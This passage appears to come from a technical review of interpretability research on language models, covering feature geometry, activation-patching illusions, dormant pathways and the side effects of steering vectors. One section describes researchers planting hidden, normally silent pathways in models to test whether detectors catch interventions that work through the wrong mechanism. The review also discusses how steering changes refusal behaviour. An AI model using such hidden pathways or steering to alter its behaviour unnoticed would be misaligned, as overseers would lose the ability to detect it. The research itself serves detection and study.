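They tested this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. All but one, the relation between a thing and its parts, appeared to have a linear representation, and most pairs were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Across 15 such contexts, it raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" against "king". The ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, but it did not in Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still did.

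The method can't eliminate crowding, because no inner product can make more than n directions orthogonal in n dimensions. The theory also permits many different matrices M, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them.

Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence that the geometry captures meaning. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* applied the same transformation to other words and found that "joy" words were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Categories of randomly chosen objects were also nearly orthogonal, as were concepts in an untrained set of word vectors. The steering tests are better evidence because they measure the model's outputs.

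Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that even when the odds between two words stay constant, their probabilities can change. Suppose a model gives "king" a probability of 40%, "queen" 10%, "leader" 40% and "person" 10%. If steering multiplies the odds of "queen" against each of the others by ten, "queen" rises to 53%. Ideally, this increase would come only from "king", but "leader" also falls to 21%, even though it is still four times as likely as "person".

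Their alternative, dual steering, moves the activation in small steps Δh that solve

Cov(γ | h) Δh = εβ

where β is the direction of a linear classifier for the concept and ε is a small number. The covariance here gives each word the probability that the model currently assigns to it, so the direction of each step depends on the input. They proved that, among all activations with the same classifier score, this method finds the one that changes the output distribution least, as measured by KL divergence. In Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, it preserved unrelated probabilities better than adding the vector directly. For example, when they steered from "maintain" to "maintains", direct addition leaked probability to the unrelated word "to".

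The proof assumes a classifier that measures only the target concept, but a contaminated classifier also measures other concepts. In addition, both methods apply to the final layer, whereas researchers usually steer earlier layers. Even so, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* builds on the causal inner product and defines a linear concept partly by the absence of side effects.

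An intervention that adds αv to a model's representation h leaves a non-target concept z unaffected if P(z | h + αv) = P(z | h), in the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Interference between unrelated features

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlap between unrelated features affects real language models. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features for each layer component of two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They measured interference as the cosine between two feature directions. To find unrelated pairs, they had a language model describe each feature and compared the descriptions.

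Most overlaps were small. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of pairs had a cosine below 0.1. But about 98% of random pairs would fall below 0.1 in that model's 512-dimensional activation space, so larger overlaps were more common than chance would produce.

Gong and colleagues then steered along one feature and measured whether words associated with the other feature became more likely to come next. The effect was larger for pairs with more interference, even after they controlled for similarity of meaning. In Pythia-70M, for example, steering along a feature for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" after "In the next week, we will go to" by 2.5 percentage points. The effects were much weaker in GPT-2 Small. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried a range of steering strengths on each sentence and recorded the most successful.

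Steering with gradients computed from the words that most activate a feature had effects about ten times larger. These effects hardly depended on the measured overlap, so overlap between autoencoder features doesn't explain them well.

Some interfering pairs appeared in several models, although the comparison was rougher for the larger ones. Cell biology interfered with patterns of punctuation in both small models and in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Numerical values interfered with emotional expressions in the same models except GPT-2 Small. Two language models judged 459,229 strongly interfering pairs whose descriptions had little in common, and at least one of them found a plausible connection in 27.7% of the pairs. Some connections were superficial, such as one between playing cards and an economist named Card. Neither model found a link between "Beethoven" and words for frustration, but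 Gong and colleagues suggest that the composer's deafness may connect them. Some apparent crowding may therefore reflect real associations in the training text.

One experiment tested whether interference transfers to larger models by taking words that activate the interfering features in the small models and placing them before prompts to the larger ones. The table shows how often these words, compared with random words, moved words of the target type into the 30 most likely next words.

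| Target words | Llama-3.1-8B: interfering / random | Gemma-2-9B: interfering / random | Llama-3.1-70B: interfering / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 20.8% / 18.2% | 12.7% / 10.7% | 28.2% / 24.5% |
| Numbers | 31.9% / 30.6% | 29.9% / 27.2% | 8.9% / 7.1% |
| Science | 20.1% / 17.9% | 20.4% / 20.2% | 48.2% / 42.2% |
| People | 19.2% / 16.9% | 25.4% / 25.0% | 21.9% / 19.6% |
| Animals | 42.8% / 40.9% | 41.0% / 38.5% | 32.8% / 31.4% |
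| Emotions | 27.9% / 29.4% | 13.9% / 13.5% | 44.9% / 40.4% |
| Colours | 22.0% / 21.0% | 13.6% / 15.7% | 19.1% / 18.4% |
| Time | 25.6% / 26.0% | 25.1% / 23.6% | 36.9% / 37.7% |

The interfering words did better in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but never by more than six percentage points, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. In a conference summary, Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition is "NOT random". Elhage and colleagues had suggested that if correlations between features determine which ones overlap, models trained on similar text should arrange them similarly. However, adding words to a prompt can influence a model through any association it has learned, so this test can't show that the same directions overlap in the larger models.

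## Interventions that put the model in states it does not reach by itself

Overlap explains how an intervention changes features that the model already uses. An intervention can also produce an activation unlike any the model produces without intervention. Later layers may then respond in ways they otherwise never do. The intervention may even produce the intended answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

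### Patching along a direction

Much of the evidence comes from activation patching, which researchers use to find where a model holds a piece of information. For example, they run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation at one place. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace the activation at that place with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation probably matters for recalling locations.

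Researchers can also limit the patch to one direction v of length one. If a and b are the activations for the two inputs, the patched activation is

b' = b + (v·a − v·b)v

This gives b the same component along v as a, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the answer can then change as expected even if the model doesn't use v to represent the feature that distinguishes A from B.

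### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

Suppose the activation at some place in the model has two entries, and is a = (1, 0) on input A and b = (−1, 0) on input B. Nothing later in the model depends on the first entry. The second entry is zero on every natural input, but if it were 1, the model would give A's answer. The model still answers A and B differently, because the information that distinguishes them reaches the output by another route, such as the residual stream.

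Now patch B from A along v = (1, 1)/√2. Since v·a = 1/√2 and v·b = −1/√2, the difference is √2, and

b' = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, so the model gives A's answer, although neither input activates that entry without the patch. Both parts of v are necessary. Patching along the first entry alone gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output, and patching along the second alone changes nothing because that entry is zero for both inputs.

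Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second one dormant. A dormant pathway is a route through the model that natural inputs don't activate but an intervention can. They also proved that an equal mixture of the two directions produces the largest change along the dormant one. If v makes an angle θ with the disconnected direction, this change is proportional to cos θ × sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees.

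The example also shows how side effects can arise. Suppose a researcher turns the patch into a general intervention that sets the component along v to 1/√2 on every input. An activation (s, 0) then becomes

((1 + s)/2, (1 − s)/2)

For inputs like B, with s = −1, the second entry becomes 1, as in the test. But on another kind of input, s might be 3 and the second entry would become −1, which could push the output the opposite way. The size and sign of the effect now depend on s, which had no influence on the output before.

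### The same effect in GPT-2

This effect is likely to occur in the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden activation vector has 3,072 entries, and the second weight matrix W₂ maps it to a vector with only 768. The null space of W₂ therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and every direction in it is causally disconnected, meaning that changes along it do not affect the MLP's output.

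Makelov and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then repeat one name and stop just before the other, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 completes this one with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add information about the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

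They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in this MLP's inner vector that controls the answer. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the intended answers. They ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8 and tested both directions on sentences with new names and wording. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference, in log-odds, for the correct name over the other one. At 100% the preference disappears on average, and above 100% it reverses.

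| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, as in the two-dimensional example. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part (here, the part that three key attention heads don't use) made little difference.

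The MLP's learned weights aren't necessary. When Makelov and colleagues computed the patch's contribution with a randomly weighted MLP, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" predicts that directions that only appear to control a feature when patched will exist wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the feature as part of its input, so its hidden activations vary with the feature, including within the null space of its output matrix W₂, where changes don't affect the MLP's output. Since W₂ can produce an output in any direction, some other change to the hidden activations will move the residual stream along the feature's direction. A patch that combines these two changes will appear to control the feature. The paper reports the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where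 such patches are nearly equivalent to rank-one edits to the model's weights.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch makes the MLP appear to represent something it plays almost no part in. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

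They first object that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects directions that both sides accept. Their example is a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which is x again. The third entry clearly carries the signal, and patching it from input 5 into input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a part in the null space of the output weights:

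(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector on the right is the disconnected part. Without it, the patch changes the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. A large drop therefore doesn't prove that a patch uses a dormant pathway.

In the same network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), which also gives an output of 5. This patch does make the second entry nonzero, which never happens on natural inputs. Makelov and colleagues concede that even here the labels depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the axes can make this direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

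Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Their own experiments gave similar figures, about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so patching one can have an effect without changing the answer. The experiment on facts can also be criticized for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair.

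The two sides disagree less about how common the geometry is. Wu and colleagues agree that it "will be common", but call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". Activations vary along directions that later computations don't use, since nothing in training prevents this. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

The dispute is mainly about what a successful patch shows about the model's own mechanism. Someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour may not mind if the patch works through an unusual pathway in the model, and Makelov and colleagues accept that fact editing is allowed to use one. But the pathway still matters if it responds differently to inputs outside the test.

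### How far interventions move activations

Dormant pathways are one possible consequence of a more general problem, in which interventions produce activations outside the natural distribution. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this divergence and studies how often it occurs.

They began with coordinate patching, which copies some entries of one activation into another. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Two of them, on the edge of the disc, are

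c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r)

Taking the first entry from the first activation and the second entry from the second gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = √2 × r

so it lies about 41% further out than any natural activation. Many other pairs produce a point inside the disc, but trying every pair is certain to produce some outside it.

The same happens with most other shapes. Coordinate patching always stays within the natural set only if the entries can take their natural values in every combination. If large values of one entry never occur with large values of another, for example, some patches will create that combination. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes allow every combination.

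Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on Llama-based language models: adding a mean-difference vector, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patching a learned subspace with a variant of DAS. They compared changed and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the average distance points must move to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They caution that a greater distance doesn't make the methods invalid.

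Some interventions appear to stay closer to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise in Gemma 3 kept the cosine between the original and changed activations above 0.99. Their length changed by at most 10%, about as much as it varies between natural activations. However, natural activations there typically had cosines of 0.997 or more with each other, which suggests that they share a large common component. The cosine may therefore stay high even when an intervention substantially changes the smaller components that distinguish one input from another.

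### Harmless and harmful divergence

Leaving the natural distribution isn't always harmful. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector d in the null space of W, then

W(h + d) = Wh + Wd = Wh

and the output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear computations. For example, if later layers depend only on whether a quantity is positive or negative, changing it from 1 to 3 is harmless, even in a combination that never occurs naturally.

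Divergence becomes harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with four-entry activations and three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive, and "B" otherwise. Each answer has two natural activations, and the difference between the answers' mean activations is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

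| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding v changes both "B" answers to "A", so the intervention passes its test. But in the fifth row, it works only through u₃, which is zero for every natural activation.

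This can cause a side effect when u₃ also influences something else. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a number c that depends on the context. The network now gives the answer with the highest score:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

At the activation (0, 0, 1, 0), the unchanged network answers "B" unless c is above 1.25. Adding v sets u₃ to 0.5, which raises the score for "A" to 0.25 and the score for "C" to c − 0.5. If c is 0.5, the answer changes from "B" to "A" as intended (ties go to "A" in this example). If c is 1, the answer changes from "B" to "C". A researcher who tested the intervention only in contexts where c is below 0.75 would see it succeed every time.

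Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, although nobody can test all of them.

They also tried to reduce divergence directly. When fitting a subspace, they penalised the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended feature values. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the intervention less accurate.

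Grant and colleagues fitted subspaces on one group of classes in a small network trained on artificial data, then tested them on another group. Across 30 fitted subspaces, those with more divergence did worse on the new classes, and divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. This links divergence to poor generalisation, but only in a very simple setting. They stress that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that an intervention avoids hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

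### Planting hidden pathways

It is hard to test such a method on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which interventions succeed through an unused route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers to them don't change. An intervention that pushes u·x above b activates the unit, which then shifts the answer.

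The planted units acted on the model in four ways. Some were new units that changed the output directly. Others pushed one existing neuron outside its normal range, and a third kind did the same to 64 neurons. The fourth kind influenced 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only the combination of their values was unusual.

The two tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen tested 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including patches of whole activations, mean-difference vectors and DAS directions. They repeated each one with the planted pathways switched off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

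They then checked whether measurements could identify these cases without that information. One was the distance from the changed activation to the nearest natural one. Another was a clamping test, which reran the model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for its answer disappears, the answer depended on abnormal activity.

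The table gives the results for the gender task as AUROC, the probability that a test scores a random wrong-mechanism success higher than a random genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Neurons outside normal range: distance / clamping | Neurons within normal range: distance / clamping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.35–0.40 / 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
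| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 / 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 / 0.70 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 / 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 / 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 / 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 / 0.39 |

Distance from natural activations did worse than chance in every row, because successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. On the verb task, distance scored at most 0.62. An intervention can therefore look normal where the researcher applies it and still cause abnormal activity in later layers.

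The clamping test scored 0.82–1.00 across both tasks when individual neurons left their normal range. The setup guarantees some of this success, because clamping a new unit that is always silent is the same as switching it off. When every neuron stayed within its range, the test scored only 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activations closer to natural ones raised most of these scores to 0.73–0.85, but the score on the gender task in Qwen stayed at chance (0.48).

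Optimising the interventions made them succeed through the wrong mechanism more often. When Liu and Chen fitted DAS directions on the gender task in models that already contained the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of the successful interventions relied mainly on those pathways. Gradient descent selects whatever direction produces the intended answer, and the planted pathway was often easier to use than the model's own. On the verb task, the share was 0.2–7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 47–76% in Qwen.

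Strong interventions can also activate a pathway that the search never encountered. Liu and Chen fitted some DAS directions on the unmodified models, then multiplied the patches by random factors between 0.2 and 4. In the Pythia models, 39–63% of the successes on the gender task relied mainly on the more visible planted pathways. Researchers often increase a steering vector's strength until the behaviour changes, so they could run into the same problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes hidden interaction effects in activation patching. According to Liu and Chen, these effects also grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

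In GPT-2, Liu and Chen reduced the problem by penalising abnormal activity in later layers while fitting the direction. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the more visible pathways fell from 98.5–100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, the penalty only made successes less frequent, and at least 92% of those that remained still used the planted pathways. Methods that steer along paths close to natural activations address a similar problem, but Liu and Chen's results suggest that keeping activations close to natural ones at the point of intervention isn't enough.

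### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the unmodified models, because planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are. They flagged a successful intervention if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference for a correct answer. For standard patches, mean-difference vectors and DAS directions, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

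These low figures mainly rule out hidden pathways that push neurons outside their normal range. In tests with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left that range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also examined only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss pathways that run through attention.

Liu and Chen got a different result in Qwen when they excluded the main directions from the search. On the verb task, they flagged 49 of 154 successes after excluding the top principal component and the ordinary DAS direction, and 47 of 155 after excluding the top four components and that direction. All of the flagged cases came from interventions at the final token in layer 20. These interventions pushed neurons outside their normal range, although the same neurons are active on natural inputs. In Pythia-6.9B, the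 same kind of search with one component excluded produced 2,232 successes across three tasks, and the test flagged none. The genuine signal in Pythia probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues' account would suggest.

Qwen has no planted pathways, so Liu and Chen can't confirm that the flagged interventions used a mechanism that the model normally doesn't. Clamping may also overstate how much an answer depends on abnormal activity, because later layers can react to the clamping itself. Liu and Chen also didn't test whether the flagged interventions had side effects on other prompts. But these interventions all produced the intended answer, so testing efficacy alone would have revealed no problem.

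## Which other behaviours change under steering

An intervention can produce the intended answer and still change other behaviours, so researchers have to measure many behaviours to find its side effects. They have done this most thoroughly for steering vectors, which they usually compute as a difference of means.

### Building and applying the vector

Ong and colleagues built their vectors in the usual way, by averaging the differences between activations with and without a behaviour. For each behaviour they used about 50 pairs of prompts that shared a template, with one version expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, at one chosen layer, and scaled the average difference to a vector v of length one. During generation, they added the vector at the same layer to every token of the prompt and the response:

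h' = h + αNv

N is the average length of the activations at that layer, so setting α = 0.02 adds a vector 2% as long as a typical activation. Other methods use the first principal component of the differences, take the difference from a single pair, or add vectors to the outputs of attention heads.

The researchers steered each model at a layer near the middle of the network, where steering reliably changed the intended behaviour: layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, 22 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. They then found the widest range of steering strengths, α, for which the text stayed coherent. No sampled response could repeat itself too much or have a perplexity, measured by the unsteered model, more than 20% above normal. The largest permitted α was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, but between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen. The side effects they measured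 are therefore changes in text that was still readable.

### Measuring 67 behaviours

Earlier studies usually checked only a few side effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether strengthening and weakening features in Claude 3 Sonnet could reduce social bias. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, the researchers tested 29 features and sometimes found off-target effects, but one feature related to neutrality reduced nine kinds of bias without harming text quality. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) warned that steering vectors tend to make models perform worse, and that many papers either didn't measure this or underestimated it.

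The 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues studied include asking clarifying questions, using humour, explaining code and refusing risky requests. They kept a steering vector only if it changed its own behaviour in the intended direction, which gave them 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They then built a cross-effect matrix, in which each cell gives the effect of steering one behaviour, A, on another behaviour, B. They estimated each cell in four steps:

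1. They took 96 prompts, 16 from each of six groups: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
2. For each prompt, they generated four responses at each of five strengths, ranging from steering against A to steering towards it.
3. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, rated how strongly each response showed B, in most cases on a scale from 1 to 4.
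4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings as α increased. They averaged the slopes of the 96 lines and multiplied the result by the width of the range of α.

For example, if α runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average slope is 10 points per unit of α, the effect is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 points. This is the difference between the strongest steering against A and the strongest steering towards it. If the effect is linear, the change from the unsteered model is half that, or 0.2 points. The effect on individual prompts can also go in the opposite direction to the average.

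Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points. Random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this check covered just six cells. The experiment could typically detect only effects of at least 0.10–0.12 points, so it may have missed many smaller ones.

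Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised "initiative" (making suggestions the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points. The number of side effects also varied. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

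### One pattern explains most of the variance

A rank-one matrix accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's cross-effect matrix, which contains the effect of steering each behaviour on the others. In a rank-one matrix, the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is the product of two numbers. The first is roughly how much steering A makes responses more elaborate, and the second is how much B increases in more elaborate responses. As responses become more elaborate, initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increase, while minimal answers and punchy writing decrease.

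Overlapping definitions of the behaviours don't seem to cause the pattern. When Ong and colleagues rated unsteered responses on the same 67 behaviours, the main pattern explained only 8.6–10% of the variance. Longer answers don't fully explain it either, because response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects. Contaminated steering vectors could still contribute, for instance if the prompts that express a behaviour also call for more detail.

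However, the elaboration axis is a poor guide to individual side effects. Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects kept most of their squared size after the researchers removed the axis's contribution. In the Gemma models, the axis accounted for 67–71% of the combined squared size of the significant effects across all behaviours, but only 41–43% across four core safety behaviours. A one-axis summary of side effects, like a low-rank approximation of activations, can explain most of the variance and still omit effects that matter.

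All these measurements depend on ratings by a language model. A second model, from a different family, ranked responses almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Agreement with a human was weaker. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and only four met the standard of agreement the team had set.

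### Why cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly

A common way to anticipate side effects is to calculate the cosine between the steering vectors for two behaviours. If the vectors point in similar directions, steering one behaviour should also increase the other. But the cosine is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B as for the effect of steering B on A.

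Two behaviours can affect each other with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues put these pairs through a stricter test that required both signs to hold up. All 39 pairs passed in Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 that they could test in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

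No symmetric score can predict both signs correctly for such a pair. If the two effects are +0.3 and −0.2, for example, the best single prediction is their average, 0.05, which is off by 0.25 for both and has the wrong sign for the second.

Opposite signs are possible even in a simple linear model, because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that measures it. Suppose two behaviours have these steering vectors v and measuring vectors r:

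v_A = (1, 0), r_A = (1, −1)

v_B = (0, 1), r_B = (0.5, 1)

Steering with v_A raises behaviour A, and steering with v_B raises behaviour B, since v_A·r_A = 1 and v_B·r_B = 1. Steering with v_A also raises B, because v_A·r_B = 0.5, but steering with v_B lowers A, because v_B·r_A = −1. These side effects occur even though the cosine between v_A and v_B is zero, which would suggest that steering one behaviour doesn't affect the other.

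In tests on behaviours left out of the fit, the ordinary cosine explained about 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. Different versions worked best in different models, so choosing the right one would require measuring the side effects first. Opposite signs can't explain all of the cosine's poor predictions, since most pairs with effects in both directions had matching signs. The cosine also doesn't account for what the later layers do with the added vector.

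Some researchers check whether a steering vector is safe by computing its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the vector's measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity is not evidence that the vector leaves refusal unchanged.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that uses different vectors for producing and measuring a behaviour:

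1. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered responses per model. For each response, they recorded the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on, and a language model rated all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour B, they fitted a linear probe, a vector r_B whose inner product with the later activation predicts the rating.
3. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
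4. To forecast the effect of steering A on B, they multiplied A's steering vector by W and took the inner product with B's probe:

forecast = (Wv_A)·r_B

A positive result means that B should increase, and a larger one means a stronger effect. The calculation is the side-effect formula α(v·w) from the discussion of overlapping features, with an added step that carries the vector through several layers. Measuring the whole matrix took about 128,000 steered responses per model, but the forecast needs none.

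The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects they had not used to choose its settings. They kept only target behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of a new steering vector.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine, adjusted for directions that all vectors share | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
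| Forecast without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Upper limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast beat the methods that need no steered responses, but it was far from the upper limit. It also did worse than copying the effects of a similar vector, which requires already having measurements for many vectors.

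For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast gave the correct sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The ordinary cosine gave the correct sign in 66–75% of cases on its own top 10%, so the difference is too small to be sure that the forecast is better. Unlike the cosine, though, the forecast also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

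The largest 10% of the forecast's predicted effects included only 18–23% of the largest 10% of actual effects, though the forecast had the right sign for 90–97% of those it included. The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is affected, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity therefore found the largest effects more often. Of the top five behaviours for each vector, 42–54% of those ranked by sensitivity were in the largest 10%, compared with 25–34% of those ranked by the forecast.

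Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the true change in activations, the predictions improved clearly only in Gemma-3-12B. But when they refitted the probes using the effects of other steering vectors, the rank correlation rose to 0.65–0.70. One likely reason is that the original probes were trained on natural activations, and steering can produce activations outside that range.

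### Comparing steering with prompting

A side effect may be acceptable if there is no better way to get the intended change. To check whether a better way exists, Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a set of 15 metrics, and used it to compare 23 methods in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods change activations, two are kinds of prompting, and two are kinds of fine-tuning. For most methods, the task was to make the models express each of 500 concepts, using 72 pairs of example responses per concept.

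Eleven of the metrics measure side effects, including changes in relevance to the question, social bias, wrongful refusals and general abilities. The researchers divided each change by the range of its metric and averaged the results, so an overall score of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

Stronger steering generally made the concept clearer in the model's output but caused more side effects. No activation method achieved a higher concept score than the main prompting method without causing more side effects. One of the best was A-PSR, which adds learned vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 2, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that trained the intervention on the model's outputs usually offered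 a better trade-off than those that computed it directly, such as difference-of-means.

The result doesn't depend much on giving every metric equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had both a higher concept score and fewer side effects than the main prompt. For more than 99.8% of the sets, no method did. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, this was still true for 89% of sets with the smaller model and 92% with the larger one. However, the ranking of methods varied by metric, so someone who cares about a single side effect might choose a different method.

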